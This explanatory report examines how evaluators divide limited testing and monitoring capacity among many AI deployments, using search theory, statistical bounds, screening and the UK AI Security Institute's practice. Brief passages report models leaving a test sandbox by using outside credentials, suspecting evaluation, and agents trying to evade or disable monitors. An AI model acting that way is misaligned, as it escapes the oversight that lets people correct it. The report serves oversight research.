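# Dividing limited testing and monitoring capacity among many AI deployments

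## What is being divided, and among what

AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators examine AI systems to learn whether they can cause serious harm or are already causing it. None of these organisations has enough testers, computing power or time to examine every system thoroughly, so they have to choose between examining a few in depth and examining many lightly. Drug reviewers, patent examiners and bank supervisors work under the same kind of constraint.

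### One week in November 2026

In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, for example, four developers released five models, or six if Anthropic's two names count separately. On Monday, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Meta introduced Muse Ember, its smallest model, the same day, in a post that ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reproduces. On Tuesday, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to general use, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and on Thursday it added Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, presents as a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab also published the weights of Inkling 2 Small, as the Japanese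 weekly digest *今週のAIニュース12選* (FORSMILE, 2026) records. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run a copy.

The week was not unusual. TecAdmin lists a new model from Alibaba, two from OpenAI and another from Google between the following Monday and Wednesday. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them since 7 October. That is about one a week over the year and two a week towards the end. The count is probably low, because it includes only three OpenAI models from those last six weeks and leaves out two that OpenAI released only to approved organisations: GPT-6 Cyber, for security research, and GPT-6 Rosalind, for biology.

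Few outside organisations get to test models before release. For Anthropic's new model, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own) and a group called Frontier Design. METR had also tested the previous Mythos, released 69 days earlier. Google entered Carbon in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026). An OpenAI update, reposted as brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes work with the same British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So the same few teams serve several developers. Those developers also launch models within days of one another. Much of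 the testing stays inside the companies, as Business Standard reported that month.

### Testing before release and watching afterwards

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a system can do or how it behaves. For instance, before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model could not complete most of the tasks without leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

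*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker so that defenders can prepare (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). A developer can often reuse an evaluation on a new model, but red-teamers have to keep inventing new attacks, and their work has no natural end. If they find nothing, the system may be robust, or they may have stopped too early.

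*Monitoring* means watching a system while it runs, to catch harmful behaviour. It lasts as long as the deployment does, whereas evaluation and most red-teaming are concentrated in the period before a launch, which may coincide with another developer's. Some red-teaming is ongoing too. In the update that brainai-pro.pages.dev reposted, OpenAI described the British institute's attacks on its safeguards as a continuing programme, separate from any single launch. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin, so that release committed the company to at least a year of monitoring. Amar Ujala counted twelve Anthropic models in 2026. If each stays in service for a year, the company has about a dozen to monitor at once, and the work on each grows with the number of people using it.

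Developers don't claim that enough testing makes monitoring unnecessary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Models that can tell a test from real use add a further difficulty. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. According to Help Net Security, the other evidence Anthropic uses includes monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts.

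Monitoring cannot replace testing either. A monitor may detect a problem only after the damage is done, and developers cannot monitor models that other people run on their own machines, as became possible with Inkling 2 Small once Thinking Machines Lab published its weights. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers of open models cannot repair vulnerabilities after release, so the safety of these models depends almost entirely on testing beforehand. Monitoring systems also need testing. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. That work presumably needs many of the same specialists as pre-release testing.

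### The four parts of capacity

*Capacity* is the skilled people, computing power, time and system access that an organisation has available for testing and monitoring. A surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, so they are better treated as separate budgets.

Testing capacity includes people with specialist knowledge. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists about psychological harms, and chemists or virologists about the help a model might give with weapons. A team with plenty of computing power but no virologist can collect ten thousand answers about pathogens and still not know whether any of them would work in a laboratory. A virologist also needs computing power, because rare failures show up only over many runs.

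Time before release is harder to increase than either. Extra testers can divide up a list of prepared questions, but they cannot as easily divide a line of attack in which each attempt builds on what the last one revealed. Testers who get the model three days before launch have to fit that work into three days.

What an outside team can test depends on its access to a model, as Anthropic's November release shows. Fable has classifiers, programs that detect and block risky requests, including exploit generation, penetration testing and most biology research tasks. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks such a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An outside team that asked about dangerous biology through an ordinary Fable account would therefore get the older model's answer. To measure what the new model can do,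 the team needs access to Mythos or a version with the safeguards off, which only Anthropic can grant.

The scarcest part tends to limit total capacity. A government that doubles an institute's computing budget may get very little extra testing if the institute is waiting for access or for chemists. The parts can substitute for each other to a small extent, mostly through automation.

### What counts as a separate deployment

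A *deployment* is a system put to use by the public, by customers or inside the company that built it. A new model is the obvious case, but an update such as the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 also counts because it changes the model itself.

One model can also become several deployments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of a single model. The public gets the one with stricter safeguards, and vetted users can apply for the other. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as an Astra model, but OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to a system card that covers only GPT-6 Cyber.

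A model's tools and surroundings matter too. Google put Hydrogen into its Gemini app, search engine, business products and developer interface. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with faster AI execution* also describes a tool called Orchestrator, which switches between Carbon and Hydrogen during a job. Sometimes only the users change. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it also opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in its access tier for authorised security work. The older model may not have changed, but more people could now misuse it.

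Internal use is also a deployment, and it is easy to overlook. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers with large software migrations during pre-release testing. Staff were therefore using the models for real work before the public launch, and any test that finished on launch day came too late for that use.

Taken literally, this way of counting never ends, because each customer who connects a model to a new database creates a slightly different system. A workable rule is to count two systems separately when the difference between them could change a test result. The number of deployments then depends on how far test results for one system apply to another.

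### When an old result still holds

Test results carry over best between configurations of the same model. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable. If Mythos cannot complete a dangerous task, adding restrictions will not give Fable the ability, so one capability test can serve both. Results from safeguard tests carry over less well, because an attempt to get past Fable's classifiers measures the strength of those classifiers and provides very little evidence about Mythos's more permissive ones.

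The case for reusing results is much weaker between successive versions, at least for behaviour. Mythos 5 went outside the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Applying September's 21% to the November model would have overstated the rate by a factor of nearly seven. The change was an improvement, but nobody could have known that without running the test again. The newest model also suspected a test more often, which might explain some of the drop.

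A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is more likely to hold for its successors than a finding that it lacks one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. A tester can reasonably assume that a more capable successor will still be able to help with known weapons, and keep the safeguards on without much new work. But any upgrade may make the model able to replace those experts, so someone has to check for that again.

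Developers can save effort by assessing only what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the November system card's section on alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) under the heading of a "delta", a difference from an earlier assessment. Assessing only the changes is sensible when the earlier work was sound, but any mistake in that work carries over into every later version. Each developer has its own rules for when an update needs a fuller assessment.

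Changing the tools around a model can also invalidate a result. Sinha and colleagues note that components that are safe on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and that careful engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts. A result for a bare model therefore doesn't establish whether the product that contains it is safe. For example, separate tests of Carbon and Hydrogen would miss any fault that appears only when Orchestrator passes a half-finished job from one to the other.

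### Coverage, depth and the alternatives

*Coverage* is the share of deployments that receive any examination. *Depth* is the effort spent on each deployment examined. When capacity is fixed and testers have already reused what they can, increasing one reduces the other. In the week of 9 November, an outside team could have spent all its time on Anthropic's model and learned nothing about the other four, or spent a fifth of its time on each of the five. Monitoring involves the same trade-off, because a company can run a cheap automatic check on every conversation or have specialists read a small sample closely.

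One good reason to test models in depth is that some harmful intentions show only across a whole conversation. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own, so a test made of single questions could miss the scam even if it were run on every model on the market.

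But an afternoon of testing may reveal a fault in a system that nobody has examined, and less impressive systems can still be important. Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models read), against $8 for Fable 5.2. Meta built it for routine steps that agents repeat all day, so it could run in far more places than a flagship model. Which consideration should take priority depends largely on how quickly new findings become rarer as a team spends longer on one system, and on how much work the team must do before it can find anything.

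Organisations can also try to loosen the constraint, most directly by adding capacity. Training specialists takes years, so Sinha and colleagues propose drawing on the red teams that companies already keep for ordinary cybersecurity. These teams would bring established methods and tools, but they would need AI expertise. A review that the paper cites found no published case of such a team exploiting an AI component.

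Automation replaces some human hours with computing power. One model can play the user in a simulated conversation while another grades the replies, at a volume no human team could read. But the graders have known faults. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that they can favour longer answers and models from their own developer, and that they may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. In an Anthropic test, a model judging proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging proposals differs from grading conversations, but the result gives little reason to remove the human reviewers.

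Developers can stagger their releases. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google gave Carbon to selected cyber defenders on 28 October and opened it generally thirteen days later. A limited release lets a company monitor a small group before monitoring everyone, although FORSMILE notes that Google gave no reason for the restriction. Thirteen days is also short for a thorough test. Spacing launches across companies would do more for the outside testers they share, but it would require competitors to agree on dates.

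The remaining option is to run fewer systems, by releasing fewer variants or retiring old ones sooner. Unlike a staggered release, this cuts the monitoring load as well as the testing load. However, the developer loses customers, and sometimes other systems depend on the ones it would retire. For example, as long as Fable sends its blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic cannot switch those two off without first finding something else to answer those requests.

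## When concentrating effort finds more, and when spreading it does

Suppose a team has 100 tester-days to divide among ten systems, and each system contains one serious flaw. Each day's work on a system has a 10% chance of finding its flaw, if nobody has found it yet. The chance that the flaw remains unfound is 90% after one day and 81% after two, so the chance of finding it within *n* days is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

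A team that spends ten days on a system has a 65% chance of finding its flaw, so if it gives all ten systems ten days each, it will find 6.5 flaws on average. If it spends 50 days on each of two systems instead, it will almost certainly find both their flaws but miss those in the other eight. Spreading the days finds far more here because the chance of finding something new on a system falls quickly. The team finds 0.1 flaws on average in its first day on a system, 0.035 in its eleventh, since it has probably found the flaw by then, and 0.0006 in its fiftieth.

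Search planners have used nearly the same formula since the 1940s, when Bernard Koopman worked on searches at sea for the US Navy. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it for a searcher who moves at random over a patch of water. It divides the searcher's path into many short legs, each with a small chance of passing the object, and multiplies together the chances of missing it on each leg. The chance of finding the object is then 1 − e^(−C), where e is about 2.718 and C is the area swept divided by the area searched. At C = 1, the searcher has travelled far enough to sweep the whole patch once, but the chance of finding the object is only 63% because some sweeps overlap and leave gaps elsewhere. A tester-day in the example equals a C of about 0.105.

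The advantage of spreading comes from that overlap. The Coast Guard compares two searchers who each have enough effort to sweep half of an area. The one who moves at random has a 39% chance of success if he covers the whole area thinly, and 31.5% if he concentrates on half of it. The other, who has a perfect sensor and never sweeps the same water twice, has a 50% chance either way. Testing with a list of prepared questions, each about a different behaviour, is probably closer to the second search. Open-ended red-teaming is closer to the random one, because testers can't easily tell which behaviours they have already ruled out.

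### The cost of getting started

The example so far assumes that a team can find flaws from its first hour. In practice, testers may first have to arrange access, connect the model to tools and learn how to get its best performance. This work takes *set-up time*, which a team must spend on a system before it can find any flaws there. The table gives the average number of flaws found when the team divides its 100 days evenly among the systems it chooses to test.

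| Systems tested | Days on each | No set-up cost | 5 days' set-up | 20 days' set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 0 |

If each system takes 20 days to set up, a team that splits its time evenly across all ten finds nothing, because its time on each runs out before testing begins. The team does best by testing three systems, where it finds about 2.3 flaws. Adding a fourth leaves only five days of testing for each, and the total drops to 1.6. If set-up takes 5 days, the best plan leaves out only about two systems.

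Extra capacity should mostly go to testing more systems, even when set-up takes a long time. If set-up takes 20 days per system, the team finds the most flaws per day when it spends about 35 days on each system, including 15 days of testing. With 200 days instead of 100, it could test six systems to about that depth and find 4.5 flaws, compared with 3.0 if it spent twice as long on the original three.

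The result also depends on whether the team has to prepare separately for each system. If the ten systems are close variants and one 20-day preparation serves them all, the team has eight days left for each and finds 5.7 flaws, more than twice as many as with separate preparation. A developer testing successive versions of its own model is probably closer to this case than an outside team that moves between developers.

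### Equal marginal returns

When some flaws matter more than others, an even split is no longer best. Koopman divided the effort so that one more unit would be worth the same everywhere the searcher is looking, a rule called *equal marginal returns*. If another day were worth more on one system than on another, the team could improve the split by moving a day to the first system.

Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe the general problem of finding an object hidden in one of several cells. Each cell has a probability of containing the object and a detection function, which gives the chance that a given amount of effort will find the object if it is there. The planner multiplies the two for each cell and looks for the allocation of effort with the highest sum. The same calculation works for AI testing if systems replace the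 cells and the harm each flaw could do replaces the probabilities.

Suppose one of the ten flaws is 100 times as harmful as each of the others, and there is no set-up time. One more day is equally valuable on every system when the worst flaw is 100 times less likely than each of the others to remain undiscovered. This takes 43.7 extra days on the system with the worst flaw, since 0.9 to the power 43.7 is about 0.01. The team then shares the remaining 56.3 days equally among all ten systems, so the system with the worst flaw gets about 49 days in total and each of the others gets 5.6.

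A manager might instead divide the days in proportion to harm, giving 92 days to the worst system and less than one to each of the others. But testing on the last 40 or so of those 92 days would find almost nothing, however harmful the flaw. If the worst flaw counts as 100 points of harm and the others as one each, the best split finds 103.5 of the 109 points on average, the proportional split 100.8 and the even split 71.0. By this measure, ignoring the difference in harm is much worse than overreacting to it.

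However, the proportional split depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If all ten flaws were in fact equally bad, it would have found only 1.8 of them. The 49-day split would still have found 5.0, not far below the 6.5 of an even split. Nobody can estimate the harm from an undiscovered flaw with much confidence, which is a strong practical reason to stop well short of a proportional split.

Sometimes the best plan leaves a system out. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the threshold below which a region should get no effort. In the example, the other nine systems would get no testing only if the worst flaw were at least about 38,000 times as harmful as the others. Small differences in risk are therefore a poor reason to leave a system untested, at least when starting to test it takes little effort.

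When getting started on each system takes a lot of effort, equal marginal returns can't determine which systems to test. Dividing effort equally among three identical systems satisfies the rule for those three, and dividing it among four does so for those four, but testing three finds more. The planner has to compare whole plans, as the table does. Koopman's version also depends on the detection curve used here. De Guenin (1961) argued that this curve suits many military searches but has drawbacks elsewhere, and extended the theory to other curves in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*.

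### What a clean result proves

A developer or regulator may be less interested in how many flaws testers find than in what it can conclude when they find none. A model that fails on 1% of trials has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 trials in a row. So 299 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at that confidence is three divided by the number of trials.

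These figures come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs. Kaur claims no new mathematics, but applies the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper, to the prompt sets that AI developers use. AdvBench, a popular set, has 520 prompts, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. But a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

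A team with 3,000 trials can make the weaker claim about ten systems, at 300 trials each, or the stronger claim about one. For a common, fairly mild failure, the weaker claim about all ten is probably more useful. But the weaker claim is nearly useless if a single failure could be a disaster and people use the system a million times a day, because a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures a day. Even the stronger claim may not be enough. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, three times what Kaur treats as a feasible maximum. For failures that rare, a team could use its whole testing budget on one system and still need another kind of evidence.

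The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 299 prompts provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the team would need around 1,000 to support the original claim. The correction is approximate, but this kind of dependence always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

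Trials are harder to count in red-teaming. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again without using what the first revealed. Even so, one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prepared prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90% of models with an elevated risk and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model has an elevated risk fall by a factor of nine. To learn as much when trying to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, a team would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures.

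The percentages in that comparison are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed, which doesn't measure how well the attacks separate dangerous models from acceptable ones.

A clean result can also mean that the test could not have found the problem. After Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons attached to its flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked Stone and colleagues to work out where the wreckage was likely to be. The team estimated from past crashes that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the impact, and gave the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the two beacons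 survived or failed independently, the ships would hear at least one 92% of the time. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the chance was only 72%.

Stone and colleagues settled on 77%, which made the area the ships had covered much less likely to contain the wreckage but didn't rule it out. They also drew a second map that assumed both beacons had failed. In April 2011, after a week of searching the seabed with sonar, a new expedition found the wreckage in an area the ships had covered thoroughly two years earlier. Tests on a recovered beacon suggested that the crash had damaged it. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that planners who treated that area as already searched would never have found the aircraft.

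The same thing can happen when two AI tests rely on one technique. If the technique doesn't work on a particular model, both tests will find nothing, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is. The best protection is to check that a test can detect something it should. During the Air France search, the sonar operators could trust their equipment because it was picking up objects as small as oil drums. For AI, Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and reporting how often the test reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish that rate. The check could still fail for a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

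### Using a cheap test to choose

If most systems are harmless, a team can give all of them a short test and reserve a longer one for those that look suspicious. This is called *screening*, and OpenAI's division between automated evaluations and deeper ones is a related idea. Suppose that 5 out of 100 systems are dangerous. A one-day test catches 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A 20-day test identifies every system correctly.

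The one-day tests take 100 days and flag 13.5 systems on average, of which four are dangerous and 9.5 are harmless. Giving each flagged system the 20-day test takes another 270 days, so the team finds four dangerous systems in 370 days. If it spent those 370 days on 20-day tests of systems picked at random, it could test 18.5 of them and would find 0.9 dangerous ones on average. Finding four that way would take 1,600 days.

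The size of this advantage depends on how many dangerous systems the quick test misses. If it caught only 20% of them, the team would find one in 310 days, and random 20-day tests would find 0.8 in the same time. At about 15% the two methods do equally well, and below that the team would find more by skipping the quick test. More false alarms also reduce the advantage, but by less. If the false-alarm rate tripled to 30%, the team would need 750 days to find its four systems, still about twice as many as random tests would find in that time.

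Repeating the quick test may not help. A second test that also catches 80% would raise the combined figure to 96% if its misses were independent of the first test's. If both tests miss the same systems, the figure stays at 80% and the team has spent another 100 days. It also has extra false alarms to investigate, unless both tests raise the same ones. A team that wants a second quick test should therefore look for one that works differently, even if it is slightly less accurate.

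A test that catches 80% of dangerous systems on average can still miss one type of danger every time, such as a gradual romance scam that single questions don't detect. If the one dangerous system in five that gets through is also the most harmful, catching the other four does little to make up for missing it.

A team can only find out what the quick test misses by giving the longer test to some systems that passed. In the example, about 86 systems pass and one of them is dangerous, so a 20-day test on a system that passed has a 1.2% chance of finding anything, compared with 30% for a system that the quick test flagged. But if the team never tests systems that passed, it will go on believing the 80% figure long after new kinds of system have made it wrong.

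### Learning where to look at the Greek border

Greece faced a version of this problem when it reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020. It could test only about 17% of arrivals for COVID-19, and roughly 2 in 1,000 travellers were carrying the virus without symptoms. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, a system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from August until the end of October. Eva used reinforcement learning, which means it adjusted its choices according to the results of earlier ones.

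Travellers had to fill in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. Eva grouped them by country, region, age and gender, and used recent test results to estimate how many people in each group were infected. It then divided the day's tests within the limits of what staff at each airport, seaport or land crossing could handle. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

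Eva sent many of its tests to the groups with the highest estimated infection rates, but it kept some for groups about which it had little recent information. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explains why. If Eva had always tested the groups that looked riskiest, within a few days it would have had no recent results for groups with moderate rates, and it could have missed a sudden rise in one of them. Greece had around 5,400 tests a day, which was enough to use some of them to gather information.

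In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as its designers estimate random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October, when fewer people were travelling, the ratio fell to 1.36. The share of travellers tested had risen from about 18% to 31%, and targeting matters less as that share grows, until it makes no difference when everyone is tested.

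Eva's designers estimate that in the peak season it also found between 1.25 and 1.45 times as many cases as would have been found by choosing travellers based on public statistics, namely their country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Models using only those statistics were little or no better than guessing at picking out high-risk countries. They scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Reported cases also tended to lag about nine days behind infections among travellers.

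Bastani and colleagues calculated these ratios by reweighting Eva's own results to estimate what random testing would have found, because Greece did not run random testing at some airports and Eva at others. The method is respectable, and it works because the researchers knew how likely Eva had been to test each kind of traveller. But the people who designed the system also evaluated it. *Nature* published the study in September 2021, and the publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), gives the same ratios as the preprint.

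AI testers shouldn't expect gains of that size. Eva ran thousands of nearly identical tests a day and received the results within two days. A team that completes a dozen long evaluations a year has far fewer results to learn from, and the systems may have changed by the time it has learned from them. The case for reserving some tests for neglected systems doesn't depend on having thousands of results, and is arguably stronger when information is scarce.

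### Inspecting people who know the rule

A developer that knows how an inspector chooses has much more control over whether it is inspected than travellers had over which group Eva put them in. If an institute tests only models above a certain size, for example, a developer can keep a risky model just below the limit. People who want to misuse a model can likewise learn which kinds of request attract a reviewer's attention. A predictable rule for choosing whom to inspect can therefore become less accurate once others know it.

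Random inspection avoids this. Suppose a developer gains 1 by skipping a required safeguard if nobody notices, and loses 9 if an inspector catches it. If the chance of inspection is *p*, its expected gain is (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. This is zero at 10%, so any higher chance deters a developer that decides by expected gain. In general, the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

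An inspector who picks one of ten developers at random each time gives each a 10% chance of inspection. One who always visits the largest developer does the same amount of work but gives the other nine no reason to expect an inspection. Each selection has to be independent of the earlier ones. If the inspector works through the ten in turn, a developer that has just been inspected knows it won't be inspected again for the next nine rounds.

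The 10% figure also assumes that an inspection always catches the offence. If inspectors work for ten days and have a 65% chance of finding the problem, as in the first example, they need to inspect about 15% of developers. The size of the gain relative to the penalty matters even more. If skipping the safeguard were worth 100 and the penalty were still 9, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 92%, so inspectors would have to visit nearly every developer. Voluntary testing is an even weaker deterrent, because a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

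Random inspection can deter only deliberate choices, so it can't stop a developer from releasing a system with a flaw the developer doesn't know about. It finds such flaws no better than the random deep tests in the screening example. It also takes a lot of testing time. To give each of those 100 systems a 10% chance of the 20-day test, the team would have to run ten tests, which would take 200 days and find half a dangerous system on average. Heavier penalties reduce the testing needed. If the loss were 99 instead of 9, the break-even chance would be 1%, which would require one test and 20 days, provided that developers believed somebody would actually impose the penalty.

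## The UK AI Security Institute: which models to test, and how deeply

In February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute said it did not have the capacity to evaluate every released model. It was three months old, had about two dozen researchers and was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains how it chose which systems to test. The institute estimated the risk that a system had harmful capabilities, using information such as the computing power used to train it, and considered how accessible the system would be. It focused on the most advanced systems, including openly released ones.

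An evaluator can often estimate both before testing starts, so these criteria are easy to apply. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the institute said it wanted something more rigorous. During its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute acknowledged that this focus could miss other risky systems. For example, a small model built for biology might be far from the frontier in general ability.

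The institute also described three levels of testing. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest that a model has become more capable in a dangerous area, the institute moves to standard testing, which takes another week or two. At this level, staff work by hand to get the model's best performance, and experts may do some red-teaming. A large jump in ability or a worrying finding leads to several weeks of elevated testing, with full red-teaming and sometimes trials of whether people do a harmful task better with the model's help.

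The institute called this scheme a work in progress and did not say how often light tests would miss what deeper ones would find. Light tests seem most likely to miss abilities that take effort to bring out, because they leave out most of that effort. Staff design and approve the experiments and draft the report before a model arrives, to save time during testing.

### Staff, money and access in 2026

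AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that the government's autumn 2026 budget added £120 million. Specialists are probably harder to add than computing capacity. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

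Access to unreleased models still depends on the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models. In September 2026, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a model that the institute's criteria would surely have put near the top of its list. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. In October, the British AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and by November it was among the testers of Mythos 5.2.

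The tests the institute disclosed in 2026 still fit the criteria from its first year, and they cover the leading open-weight models as well as the leading closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a thorough test of a closed model also gives several months' warning of what open models will be able to do, and each open model needs only enough testing to confirm the gap. But the gap can change, since it was six to ten months through most of 2025.

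The minister did not name every model under test, so outsiders can't work out the institute's coverage. Four companies released 44 major models in less than a year, so the institute is unlikely to have tested all of them in depth.

The same problem is harder for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual funding. It also relies on developers to volunteer. METR has a narrower focus than the British institute, which also studies weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour. Evaluators can save effort by sharing material. For example, the British institute used 211 of METR's software tasks in the work on computing budgets described below.

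How long a test needs to be depends on what it is meant to find. The institute's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If gaps appear that quickly, a team that already has its own attack tools should find plenty of them by spending a few days on each of many models. Measuring the most a model can do takes longer, because the model itself may need many hours to do it.

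### Why a token budget stops long tasks first

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools. In a cyber test, it issues a command, reads the output, reasons about it and issues another, using tokens at every step. A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens the agent may use in one attempt. If the agent hasn't finished when the budget runs out, the testers stop it and record a failure, even if the next command would have completed the task.

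Token budgets keep tests affordable and comparable, and until recently they made little difference to the results. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens were mostly wasted. In March 2026, AISI and its partner Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this had changed with models released since November 2025. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens and concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

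AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers several kinds of task. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. With a lower token limit, testers would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks.

Those late successes come mostly from long tasks. The institute took 78 of its own cyber tasks and METR's 211 software tasks, and compared the time each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time. Because this pattern held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, the institute thinks that longer tasks require more tokens, and that inefficient agents are only part of the explanation.

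*The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that the institute tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens for each hour of human work. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would be enough only for tasks that take a person up to about an hour and 40 minutes. This conversion is rough because the rate varies a lot between tasks.

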